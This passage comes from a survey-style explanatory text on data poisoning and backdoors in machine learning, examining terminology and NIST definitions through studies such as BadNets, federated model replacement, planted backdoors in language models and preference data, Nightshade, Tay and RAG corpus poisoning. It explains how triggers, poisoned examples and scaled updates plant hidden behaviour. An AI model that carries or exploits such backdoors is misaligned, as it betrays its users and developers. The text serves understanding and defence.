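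The other study concerns availability poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text after training on randomly corrupted data. The damage Δ approximately followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

They prove that in a wide class of smooth models the exponent a must be 2. In the restaurant example, a share ε of 110-minute reports shifts the mean by 100ε minutes, which increases the average squared error on clean reports by (100ε)². Doubling the share from 1% to 2% therefore raises the damage from 1 to 4. For language models, Halder and colleagues found that a was not a whole number and varied with the model's size and the length of training.

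More clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained only on poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German did so at most 2.0% of the time. After training on 50,000 poisoned examples mixed with a million clean ones, it answered in German 84.0% of the time on average. The clean examples were number sequences, and the rate was zero when general instruction data replaced them. Training on mostly poisoned data was close to unstable at the learning rate used, which may partly explain why the rate was so low without clean data.

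These results affect threat models that measure the attacker's power as a percentage of the training data. Carlini's 2021 study, for instance, limited the attacker to less than 1% of the unlabelled data, a figure researchers had used for over ten years. If a rule treated anything below 0.001% as harmless, the same 250 documents would count as a threat to Souly and colleagues' smallest model but not to their largest. The results do not affect NIST's definition, because it sets no minimum size for "part of the training data".

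The limits from learning theory also use percentages, and they remain correct. At a malicious noise rate of 0.00016%, the lowest average error that a fixed decision rule can guarantee on ordinary inputs is also about 0.00016%. A trigger phrase almost never occurs in ordinary inputs, so a model can meet that guarantee and still fail every time the trigger appears.

### Relations between features

In the attack on CLIP, the poison changes how the model relates pictures to text. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts several such attacks in a separate class, "modality misalignment". One of them makes a model describe pictures of one concept as if they showed another.

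An attack can also target the relation between two features of the same picture. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, study models that generate new pictures. Suppose that half of 100 portraits show a smile and half show glasses, with 25 portraits for each of the four combinations. The attacker adds glasses to 10 of the portraits that have only a smile, and removes the glasses from 10 that have only glasses. There are still 50 smiles and 50 pairs of glasses, but they now tend to occur together:

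| | Glasses | No glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 25 → 35 | 25 → 15 |
| No smile | 25 → 15 | 25 → 35 |

A generator that learns from the altered portraits will produce smiles and glasses at the normal rates, and each picture may look fine, but across the whole collection the two will appear together too often. Another model trained on these pictures could learn that people with glasses smile more.

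In the general definition, the attacker adds ε to the probabilities of "both" and "neither" and subtracts ε from the other two. The frequency of each feature stays the same because the changes cancel out in every row and column. Mohus and colleagues measure the association with a correlation coefficient, which rises from 0 to 0.4 in the example. A negative ε makes the features less likely to occur together.

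They tested the attack on two image generators, using photographs of celebrities and of food. The associations changed significantly, while the frequency of each feature and the quality of the pictures stayed about the same. Someone could detect the change by comparing the frequency of every pair of features with the clean data, but 40 features make 780 pairs, and the attacker can pick features nobody has recorded. They suggest that language models are also vulnerable, but they did not test any.

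Associative poisoning meets NIST's definition, but it does not fit the usual division into availability and targeted attacks, because it neither lowers output quality nor makes the model get a chosen input wrong. Mohus and colleagues contrast it with backdoors in generative models, which they say always require some control over training. That claim is too broad if it includes language models, because Souly and colleagues planted backdoors through the data alone.

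### Fine-tuning and human preferences

Most of the vocabulary of supervised learning applies again in fine-tuning, because the data usually consist of prompts with the desired answers. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two language models to classify computer security alerts as malicious or benign. They added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign, to 1,000 correctly labelled alerts. Both models then classified every malicious alert from Alice in the test set as benign.

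They call this a backdoor, but it is also label flipping against a subpopulation. The effect is smaller than it first appears, because even after fine-tuning on clean data, one model misclassified 71% of Alice's malicious alerts and the other misclassified 20%. In their scenario, the attacker fine-tunes the model and then publishes it, which requires more than control over part of the data.

A wrong label is harder to define when the answer is free text. In the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, each poisoned example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. That answer might be factually accurate and count as a wrong label only because the developer wants the model to refuse. Whether such an example is clean-label depends on the developer's policy as well as the facts.

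Developers also train chatbots on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and their choice of the better one is the label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An attacker who gets a job comparing answers can flip labels by picking the worse one. If the attacker also writes the prompts, the attack can include a trigger. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor through preference data. The poisoned comparisons train the reward model, but the attacker's target is the chatbot, which may never train on them directly. NIST's short definition still covers this case because it does not require the target to be the model trained on the poisoned data.

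## Data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoors

The 250 poisoned documents and Alice's mislabelled alerts each produced a backdoor, but the two attackers needed different kinds of access. The attacker that Souly and colleagues studied only has to put text where a developer will collect it. In Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario, the attacker trains the model and then publishes it. The terms "data poisoning" and "model poisoning" describe how an attacker changes a model, the first through its training data and the second through its parameters or training process. Both can result in a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger.

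### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who cannot afford to train a neural network and pays someone else to do it. The user specifies the network's design, gets back a set of parameters, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on examples the user has kept aside. A malicious trainer wants a network that passes this check and misbehaves later. Let P(x) = 1 if the input x has the trigger and 0 if it does not. The trainer's network then has to meet two conditions:

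accuracy on the user's own examples ≥ a\*

F_adv(x) ≠ F_honest(x) whenever P(x) = 1

Here a\* is the accuracy the user demands, and F_honest is the network an honest trainer would have delivered. Neither condition depends on how the trainer meets it. Gu and colleagues allow the trainer to add training examples, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the parameters by hand.

They attacked mainly through the training data. In one experiment they copied some of the MNIST digits, put a bright pixel in the corner of each copy, changed its label and added it to the training set. They tried all 90 ways of relabeling one digit as another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of digits with the pixel.

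A second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. With a yellow square as the sticker, the network misread 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. A picture of a bomb worked on 94.2% of stop signs, but average accuracy fell to 87.1% and accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a user who checked each type of sign separately might have rejected the network.

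Many later papers cite *BadNets* as an example of data poisoning, but in its experiments Gu and colleagues also did things that someone who only supplies data could not do. In some of the digit attacks, training did not converge until they changed its settings. They also edited parameters directly. After they retrained the US network to recognise Swedish signs, it correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. They then went back to the US network and multiplied the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20. The Swedish network made from this version correctly classified only 45.1% of signs with the trigger, but its accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

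### Altered updates in federated learning

The term "model poisoning" comes from research on federated learning, a way of training one model on many people's devices without collecting their data. In each round, a central server sends the current joint model to some of the participants, such as phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and sends back the change in the parameters, called an update, and the server combines the updates. If G is the joint model, Lᵢ the model that participant i has trained, n the total number of participants and η a constant that sets the size of each step, the new joint model is

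G′ = G + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G)

with the sum running over the participants in that round. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, pointed out that a participant can send any update at all. An attacker who wants the joint model to become X can send (n/η)(X − G), which cancels the factor η/n. They call this model replacement. It works best late in training, when the honest updates nearly cancel out.

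Suppose the joint model is the single threshold from the four-example classifier, now at 5. Ten participants hold numbers between 0 and 10, all of them take part in every round, and η is 1. Nine are honest and send an update of 0. The tenth is an attacker who wants to move the joint threshold to 8. An update of 3 would move it only to 5.3, but an update of 30 would move it to 8. An update of 30 means a local threshold of 35, which no training on numbers between 0 and 10 could produce. An attacker who could poison only the data on one device could raise that device's threshold to at most 10, and the joint threshold to at most 5.5.

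*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that this dilution is why a basic backdoor attack does not work in federated learning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model replacement with data poisoning on an image classifier with 100 participants, ten of them in each round. They wanted the classifier to label certain cars, such as green cars or those with racing stripes, as birds. One attacker using model replacement in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, after which it gradually declined. One attacker who only poisoned local data failed to plant the backdoor. When attackers could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of the participants did as well as data poisoning with 20%.

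According to the introduction of the same paper, 8 attackers using model replacement among 80,000 participants were as effective against a next-word prediction model as 400 using data poisoning. The results section instead gives 0.01% and 2.5% of participants, and 2.5% of the 83,293 participants is about 2,080. Model replacement needed far fewer attackers on either figure, but how many fewer is uncertain.

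The model-replacement attackers also trained on mislabelled images of cars before they scaled up their updates. *CRFL* (2021), a later study of defences, likewise assumes that attackers train on poisoned local data, enlarge the resulting updates and send them all in the same round. Model poisoning in federated learning therefore often includes data poisoning as a step.

Researchers disagree about how realistic model replacement is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers it less realistic than sending ordinary backdoored updates over many rounds, which requires no privileged access, although a lone attacker's backdoor may fade between rounds. But model replacement doesn't require control of the server either, because the attacker only needs to control what their own device sends. The very large update it uses is conspicuous if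 the server can inspect it, but some systems prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined result.

### Routes and results

An attacker can also tamper with the training code. This code computes the loss that the model learns to minimise, so an altered version could reward the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 attack of this type. Changes to the code count as model poisoning because they work through the training process, but they have their own column here because they require different access from a false update.

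| Result | Through training data | Through parameters or updates | Through training code or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes | Federated participants whose updates stop the joint model from converging | "Sponge" poisoning by an outside trainer, which slows the model down |
| Targeted poisoning | Altered dog pictures that get one fish classified as a dog | A federated attack on one randomly picked image | |
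| Backdoor | 250 documents containing a trigger phrase and gibberish | Model replacement | An altered loss function |
| Weaker resistance to evasion | | A federated attack that replaces a hardened model with an ordinary one | |

The attacks in the empty cells are possible, though the table gives no examples of them. For instance, a trainer with full control could make a model misclassify one chosen picture.

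Cinà and colleagues argue that an outside trainer can't usefully deliver a model with a high error rate, because the customer would test it and send it back. The availability example in the last column therefore targets speed instead of accuracy.

The bottom row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023). Developers can harden a model against evasion by training it on disguised inputs. In this attack, a participant undoes the hardening with model replacement, a technique invented for planting backdoors. The title describes it as a backdoor attack, and like a backdoor it keeps accuracy on ordinary inputs high, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal it. But no particular pattern triggers the errors, and anyone who knows how to evade an unhardened model can benefit. According to the paper, the simplest version is unrealistic because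 the attacker would need to have an unhardened model ready.

The columns can overlap too. Suppose altered code stamps a trigger on some pictures as it loads them but leaves the stored files untouched, so a defender who searched those files would find nothing. The attack meets NIST's definition of data poisoning because the model trains on poisoned pictures, but the attacker carried it out by changing the code. "Data poisoning planted through the training code" describes this better than either term alone.

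### Is a backdoor a kind of poisoning?

Cinà and colleagues divide data poisoning into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks, which they group together because all three interfere with training. But they also apply the term to attacks in which the attackers "gain some control over the learning process", as when a user hires an untrusted trainer. By that definition, a network with hand-edited weights could count as data poisoning even if all its training data were clean. NIST's definition avoids this by covering backdoors planted through the data but not those planted by editing parameters.

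Other authors list the two terms side by side. The full title of *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* includes "Data Poisoning, Backdoor Attacks, and Defenses", and the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues has "Backdoor and Data Poisoning Attacks" in its subtitle. But the text of the benchmark treats backdoor and "triggerless" attacks as the two broad categories of poisoning, so a title is poor evidence of how a paper defines the terms.

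The main reason to distinguish backdoor attacks from triggerless poisoning is that backdoor attacks happen in two stages. An attacker who flips labels has nothing more to do after training, but a backdoor has no effect until someone presents the trigger, for example by putting the sticker on a stop sign. Both Cinà and colleagues and Schwarzschild and colleagues write that a backdoor attacker alters inputs at deployment as well as training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that a backdoor affects any image with the trigger, while triggerless attacks usually affect one chosen image, but they do not consider this difference essential.

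Backdoors triggered by stickers or pixel patterns require someone to alter the inputs, but not every backdoor does. The federated attack on green cars is what Bagdasaryan and colleagues call a semantic backdoor, in which the trigger is a feature of the scene. In their example, an attacker wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. The attacker can't alter the images from the cars' cameras, but doesn't need to because the advertisement is already on billboards. Inputs containing the trigger must appear for a backdoor to work, but they can come from the attacker, a stranger or chance.

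The word "semantic" is ambiguous. Cinà and colleagues call a trigger "semantical" if it alters the input but preserves its meaning, such as sunglasses added to a face. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call a backdoor "semantic" if it works on digital inputs that nobody has modified. Sunglasses worn in front of a camera fit both definitions, but sunglasses edited into a photograph fit only the first.

Natural triggers also make backdoors hard to distinguish from subpopulation poisoning. If an attacker labels every green car in a training set "bird", green paint is the trigger, but the attacker has also flipped the labels of a subpopulation, as with Alice's alerts. Gu and colleagues' formal definition doesn't separate the two, because P(x) can be any property the attacker picks. The term "backdoor" is more informative when the trigger is rare in ordinary inputs, because the damage then stays hidden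 until someone uses the trigger.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues go further and argue that pixel-pattern backdoors are "strictly weaker" than evasion, because an attacker who can edit an input's pixels could compute a change that fools an unpoisoned model without interfering in training. This comparison covers only the final misclassification. Gu and colleagues note that a backdoor lets the attacker choose what the trigger looks like, whereas in evasion the changes that work depend on the model. They also expect backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers find a remedy for evasion.

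### What "trojan" refers to

In computer security, a Trojan horse is a program that does something useful while hiding a harmful function. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to machine learning and defines three terms. A backdoor is a malicious modification of a network that gives an attacker some control over its outputs. Data poisoning is the process by which an attacker adds malicious data in the hope of introducing a backdoor. A trojan model is one that seems to do a harmless task but switches to harmful behaviour when it receives a trigger.

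This definition separates the route from the result, but it makes data poisoning too narrow. The senders of the dictionary emails wanted legitimate mail to end up in the spam folder and had no interest in a trigger. Their attack would not count as data poisoning unless "some control" over a network's outputs includes making the network less accurate in general.

The paper doesn't keep to its own definition of "trojan" either. It also mentions trojans that an attacker inserts into a model, "trojan data points" in the training set, "trojan inputs" and a "trojan attack". The word can therefore mean the model, the thing hidden in it, the examples that put it there, or the whole operation. "Backdoored model", "trigger", "poisoned example" and "backdoor attack" are less ambiguous.

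Lin and colleagues' experiment shows that a user can set off a backdoor without the attacker supplying the trigger. They poisoned one fifth of a fine-tuning dataset of coding questions. The trigger was an ordinary request for encryption code, and the poisoned answer contained a key chosen by the attacker. With some training settings, the model reproduced a 100-character key exactly. A user who happened to send that request would get the poisoned answer, although in the paper's example a slightly reworded request did not set off the backdoor.

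### A proposed vocabulary

This kind of confusion led Fendley and colleagues to systematically review the literature on language models. They searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for work since 2018 that matched at least one term from each of three lists: words for poisoning (including "trojan", "backdoor" and "trigger"), names of language models, and words for training. They excluded attacks on models that had already been trained and attacks on agents and other systems built around a model. This left 65 papers, from which they recorded 34 traits. They acknowledge that the search would have missed relevant papers that used other words.

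They conclude that the term "poisoning" is "underspecified". Some researchers use it only for altering data that a victim then trains on, while others also use it for attacks in which the attacker alters both the data and the training process and delivers a finished model. They cite *BadNets* as an example of the first usage, which is a poor choice because the attacker in *BadNets* trains the model.

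They also found several meanings of "stealthiness". It can mean that people or programs have trouble detecting the poisoned data, that the attacker poisons only a small fraction of the data, that the labels are correct, or that the model still performs well on clean inputs. An attack can be stealthy in one sense but not in another. For instance, a nonsense word inserted into 0.1% of the examples is rare, but anyone who reads one of those examples will see it.

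To avoid this confusion, the review gives each property its own name. The "poison rate" is the share of the training data that the attacker poisons, and "efficiency" describes how the attack's success depends on that rate. "Clean label" refers to the labels, and "clean performance" to ordinary accuracy. "Input stealthiness" is how well the poisoned data escape detection, and "model stealthiness" is how well the poisoned model escapes it. This is an improvement, although the review later discusses efficiency and clean labels under the heading of stealthiness.

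They describe the attack itself with four choices. The poison set contains the examples the attacker picks, the trigger function T changes their content, and the poison behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do. The last choice, deployment, covers whether the attack is data or model poisoning. Together with a function L that changes the labels, T turns an example (x, y) into

𝒫(x, y) = (T(x), L(y))

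The attack success rate is the attack's average success on test examples in the poison set after 𝒫 is applied to them. Either function can be "concrete", such as inserting a fixed word, or "meta", such as rewriting a sentence in a different style.

### Attacks without a trigger

Fendley and colleagues handle attacks without a trigger by letting T be the identity function, T(x) = x, which they call an "identity trigger". In Alice's example, the poison set is every malicious alert from Alice, T leaves the alerts unchanged, and L changes each label to "benign".

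It suits the dog and fish pictures less well, because the attacker alters the dogs during training but leaves the fish alone at deployment. The review allows the trigger to differ between the two stages, but its formula for the success rate uses the same 𝒫, and therefore the same T, for both. Taken literally, the formula requires the attacker to alter the fish too. Using separate functions, T_train and T_test, would solve this.

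Availability poisoning is a bigger problem because it does not target particular inputs. If every test example belongs to the poison set, clean performance is undefined because there are no clean examples to measure it on, and if none does, the attack success rate is undefined. This matters for language models too, since Halder and colleagues studied general damage of this kind. One could report only the overall loss of performance, but then the split between poisoned and clean inputs serves no purpose.

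The formula, like the notation for label flipping and clean-label attacks, treats every poisoned example as an altered version of a genuine one. It also doesn't cover deletion, which Fendley and colleagues themselves call understudied.

### Attackers who control both data and training

Under the review's definitions, data poisoning modifies "the training data only", and any attack that modifies the training procedure is model poisoning, even if it also changes the data. NIST's definition of data poisoning doesn't include "only", so an attack that changes the data and the procedure is both data poisoning and model poisoning. The review's definitions give each attack a single label, but for attacks such as model replacement, that label leaves out the poisoned data.

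Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario fits neither of the review's two categories. Their attacker fine-tunes the model in the normal way, so this is not model poisoning as the review defines it. Nor is it data poisoning, in which the review says the victim trains the model.

One of the 34 traits in the review, whether the attacker trained the model, distinguishes such cases better than either label. A developer who trains on a poisoned file can at least search it for suspicious examples, but someone who downloads a finished model may have only the model to examine. A clear description of an attack therefore includes what the attacker altered, who ran the training and what the victim received.

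## Intent: accidental errors, protest and self-protection

The earlier sections covered deliberate attacks, but training data can also contain accidental errors, and some people alter data to protect their own work. NIST's short definition requires an adversary but gives no criteria for being one. In its longer account, NIST (2025) describes attacks on availability and integrity as "deliberate interference" with a system. This excludes accidents but does not specify what the person must intend.

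A more useful test for data poisoning than malice is whether someone added, changed or removed data to influence what a model learns. The malware clusters showed that malice alone is not enough.

### Errors that nobody planted

Annotators get tired, follow vague instructions and disagree about ambiguous pictures. Researchers call the resulting mistakes label noise. It isn't data poisoning by the core definition, because nobody is trying to influence the model.

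Accidental errors can do the same damage as attacks. They need not be random, and an annotator who mistakes every husky for a wolf mislabels a whole subpopulation. With the four-example classifier, a clerk who marks the 8 as A by mistake does exactly as much damage as the attacker did. A practical reason to keep intent in the definition is that an attacker can adapt. If the owner switches to an algorithm that resists this error, the clerk will keep making the same mistake, while an attacker can study the new algorithm and design different poison.

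Text from language models now ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train later models. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov et al., 2023) studied the effect of training on such text and named it "model collapse". Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose 2 of 100 documents mention a village, and a model that has learned this rate writes 100 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the village is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. In that case, a model trained only on those documents can't learn about the village. If every later model trains only on 100 documents from the one before, mentions of the village eventually vanish in 98% of cases and spread to every document in the other 2%.

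Shumailov and colleagues write that generated data pollutes the next training set, but the resulting model collapse doesn't require an attacker. People who publish generated text usually just want to fill a web page. Someone who published the same text to make later models worse would be poisoning them.

Test questions can also leak into training data, for instance when someone posts them online, and a model may then score well because it has seen the answers. Brown, Mann and colleagues called this "contamination" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They tried to remove overlaps between the training data and their tests, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

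The core definition excludes this accident too. The model may be no worse, but its score is misleading. A developer who deliberately trained on the test questions would be cheating the people who rely on the score, not attacking the model. But an outsider who posted the questions with wrong answers, hoping models would learn those answers, would be attempting data poisoning.

"Contamination" has several other meanings in this field, and most of them do not require an adversary:

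| Where the word occurs | What it means | Is an adversary necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust statistics | Some of the data come from a different distribution | No, though proofs often assume the worst case |
| Nelson and colleagues' study of spam filters | An adversary controls some of the training data | Yes |
| Nkashama and colleagues' study of intrusion detectors | Attack traffic is mixed into the normal training traffic | No, since a recording can pick it up by chance |
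| Tests of language models | Test questions appear in the training data | No |

### Artists and data owners

*Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), by Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, describes Nightshade, a tool artists can use to alter their pictures before posting them. It slightly changes a picture of a dog, for example, so that a person still sees a dog but an image generator represents it as something like a cat. If a developer trains a generator on enough of these pictures with captions that mention a dog, it starts to produce cats when someone asks for a dog. Shan and colleagues report that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the output for a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL. They propose the tool as a last defence against companies that ignore requests not to collect an artist's work.

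The core definition covers Nightshade, because the artists control part of the training data and alter it to change what the generator learns. They count as adversaries because in a threat model the word means an opponent of the system's owner, even though the owner may be the one in the wrong. The word may seem unfair, since the pictures are the artists' own and the changes have no effect unless someone trains on them. Shan and colleagues use "poisoning" in the title of their Nightshade paper.

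*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) has a different aim, which is to make data useless for training. In the bilevel problem described earlier, the attacker maximises the trained model's error. Huang and colleagues instead look for small changes δᵢ that make the training examples as easy as possible:

min over θ, min over δ: Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Suppose every photograph of Ann in a face-recognition dataset contains the same faint pattern, and nobody else's photographs do. A model can identify Ann during training by the pattern alone, so it may learn little about her face and fail to recognise her in photographs without the pattern.

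Huang and colleagues present this as a way to protect personal data. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats such changes as poisoning. They fit the core definition, since the owner alters data to influence training. But the harm can be slight when only some of the data are altered. A model trained on the mixture does about as well as one trained on the clean part alone, so the developer loses only the benefit of the altered data, which the owner could have withheld anyway.

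*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) treats it as unrealistic for an attacker to control an entire training set, but a company that publishes its own dataset controls all of it.

### Poison as a property of the data

As the restaurant's reports showed, an accident and an attack can produce the same file. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about pictures. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to label a picture as a cat if someone had added a hat to it. The hat works as a backdoor trigger, but hats also occur naturally in the collection.

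In their second example, nobody changed the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the whole photograph as "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10.

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as a function φ that gives 1 for pictures with some property and 0 for all others. A function that detects cats' ears and one that detects a trigger both fit this definition. They conclude that looking for backdoors is ill-defined without some assumption about the data or the attack. They support this with examples, not a formal proof. They call the pictures with hats only "somewhat" realistic, but expect that more careful editing could make them look unmodified.

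If they are right, a definition of data poisoning has to refer to how the data got into the file and why, as well as to what the file contains. NIST's definition does this by requiring an adversary. Attacks and accidents would still be different, because an investigator with the upload records could tell pasted hats from real ones even if no algorithm could do so from the pictures.

It also doesn't show that detection is hopeless. Khaddaj and colleagues propose one assumption that makes the task possible, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure strength as

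s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on examples that have the feature, after training on k other examples that have it. A feature is strong if one more example makes a large difference. To illustrate the measure, they put a red square on 1% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

Khaddaj and colleagues' method removes the training examples that contain the strongest feature. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, the method may remove the natural feature's examples instead. They accept this because the natural feature would make a more effective trigger. That is reasonable for an owner who wants a reliable model, but the owner still won't know whether anyone attacked.

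Reconstructing a trigger is a separate task from detecting one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can reconstruct a trigger condition planted through labels if the defender already has examples marked by whether they contain the trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues write that the tennis ball would count as a backdoor attack by most definitions. Their formal definition seems to allow this, because it limits how many training examples the attacker may change but doesn't clearly require the attacker to change any. The tennis ball isn't data poisoning by NIST's definition, though, since the attacker controls none of the training data. Adding the ball to a photograph to fool a trained model is evasion.

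### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it posted racist messages. Cinà and colleagues cite Tay as evidence that poisoning already happens in practice, and write that it learned offensive statements from its users. But reports from the time suggest that much of the offensive text was not learned.

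Tay had a command, "repeat after me", that made it post whatever the user wrote next. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) drew on a search of more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and attributed many of the nastiest to copying. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a security blogger's post, attributes almost all of the objectionable tweets to dictation. The blogger reports examining tens of thousands of tweets, but describes the examples he posted as a small, non-random sample. The post also calls the command a "backdoor", in the older sense of an unprotected way into a program.

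Exploring Possibility Space (2016), another blog, reconstructed the timing. Users of the message board 4chan started a thread about Tay at 11:00 and spent hours trying to provoke it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user came across the command, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. The blogger at first called this poisoning, thinking that Tay stored the dictated text and reused it in later conversations, but withdrew the claim in an update because they found no evidence of reuse. The blogger had no access to Tay's code, and the two blogs are not independent, since the flyingpenguin author's findings prompted this investigation.

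Some offensive replies did not come from the command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Tay could have learned this from hostile users or from data that Microsoft collected before the launch. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft had built Tay from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians.

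Other reports give learning a larger role. The Washington Times (2016) reported that Tay first repeated racist comments and then began to use the language in its own tweets. Walker (2016) mentioned the command but added that Microsoft had programmed Tay to learn from its conversations. Microsoft's statements are ambiguous. It attributed the inappropriate responses to Tay's learning in a statement quoted by Ingram (2016), but in another, which appears in DW's *A racist machine*, it blamed users for a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

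Getting the chatbot Tay to repeat a sentence in a tweet is not data poisoning, because repeating a sentence does not change the model. Tay would count only if it trained on users' messages and some users sent those messages to change what it learned. Microsoft's description makes the training plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much took place. Tay is therefore a weak example of data poisoning, although many users clearly meant to make it misbehave.

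Exploring Possibility Space also quotes a developer whose own chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after he activated it. He traced the change through the logs to one abusive user. This is better evidence of learning, though it rests on one comment in an online forum. The user's intent is unknown, and this was data poisoning only if the user wanted to change the chatbot rather than simply talked that way, even though the chatbot would have learned the same things either way.

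### Gmail, VirusTotal and image search

The Gmail spam filter is a stronger example. In the usual account, spammers reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail so that the filter would learn to let it through. Nobody would do this on that scale by accident, and if the filter trained on those reports, it was label flipping. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), based on experience at Google, defines data poisoning as feeding adversarial training data to a classifier. The most common form Bursztein reported seeing was "model skewing", in which attackers try to pollute the data. This is evidence of attempts, which count as data poisoning once a model trains on the data.

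The VirusTotal case is less clear. Someone used metame, a program that rewrites code, to make many variants of one piece of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment) and uploaded them to VirusTotal. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists this as "Ingest Poisoning" and notes that the variants did not always run but were still classified as the original was. Another description, *added VirusTotal case-study*, says that most of the variants would not run, that several security companies classified them as the same ransomware family, and that they poisoned the dataset used by machine-learning models.

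The classifications are weak evidence of poisoning. An antivirus program that recognised the variants by their similarity to the original would have classified them in the same way without training on them. Establishing data poisoning would require knowing that a model trained on the variants and that the uploader wanted to influence it. The uploader might instead have wanted to find out which variants escaped detection, which would be preparation for evasion.

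The extremists who labelled pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" had a clearer purpose. Cinà and colleagues describe this as poisoning Google's image search, both in their survey and in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, but neither description identifies a model that trained on the pictures. A search engine can find a picture without any training by matching the query to the words beside the picture. Few ordinary web pages are likely to contain that phrase, so a small number of false captions could dominate the results. If that is all that happened, the extremists manipulated a search index. It was data poisoning only if a model, such as one that ranks search results, also trained on the false captions.

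## Attacks after training: retrieval databases, agent memory and tool descriptions

The false captions on the oven pictures may have corrupted only a search index, which a system consults but does not learn from. Since about 2023, researchers have called many similar attacks on language models "poisoning". The attacker plants text in a database, an assistant's memory or a tool's description, and a model that has finished training reads it. Some researchers treat these attacks as a new form of poisoning, while others think they only corrupt the inputs to an unchanged model.

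### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model's training data end at some date, so the model lacks information about later events. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around this by giving the model relevant documents along with each question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into two steps.

The first step is retrieval from a database of texts T₁, T₂ and so on. One network, the question encoder f_Q, turns the question Q into a list of numbers, and a text encoder f_T does the same for each text. The retriever gives every text a score

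S(Q, Tᵢ) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ))

where Sim measures how similar the two lists are, and selects the k texts with the highest scores. In the second step, the language model reads the question together with these texts and writes an answer.

Suppose a customer asks when a shop opens, and the database contains the shop's web page, which gives nine o'clock. The retriever finds the page and the model answers "nine". If the shop changes its hours, the system's owner only has to replace the page, without retraining the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced the method, calls the database a "non-parametric memory", in contrast to the "parametric memory" in the model's weights.

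### Corpus poisoning

Anyone who can add to the database can try to change the answers. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, attacked the retrieval step and called this "corpus poisoning". They designed passages that a retriever would rank highly for many different questions, including ones the attacker had never seen.

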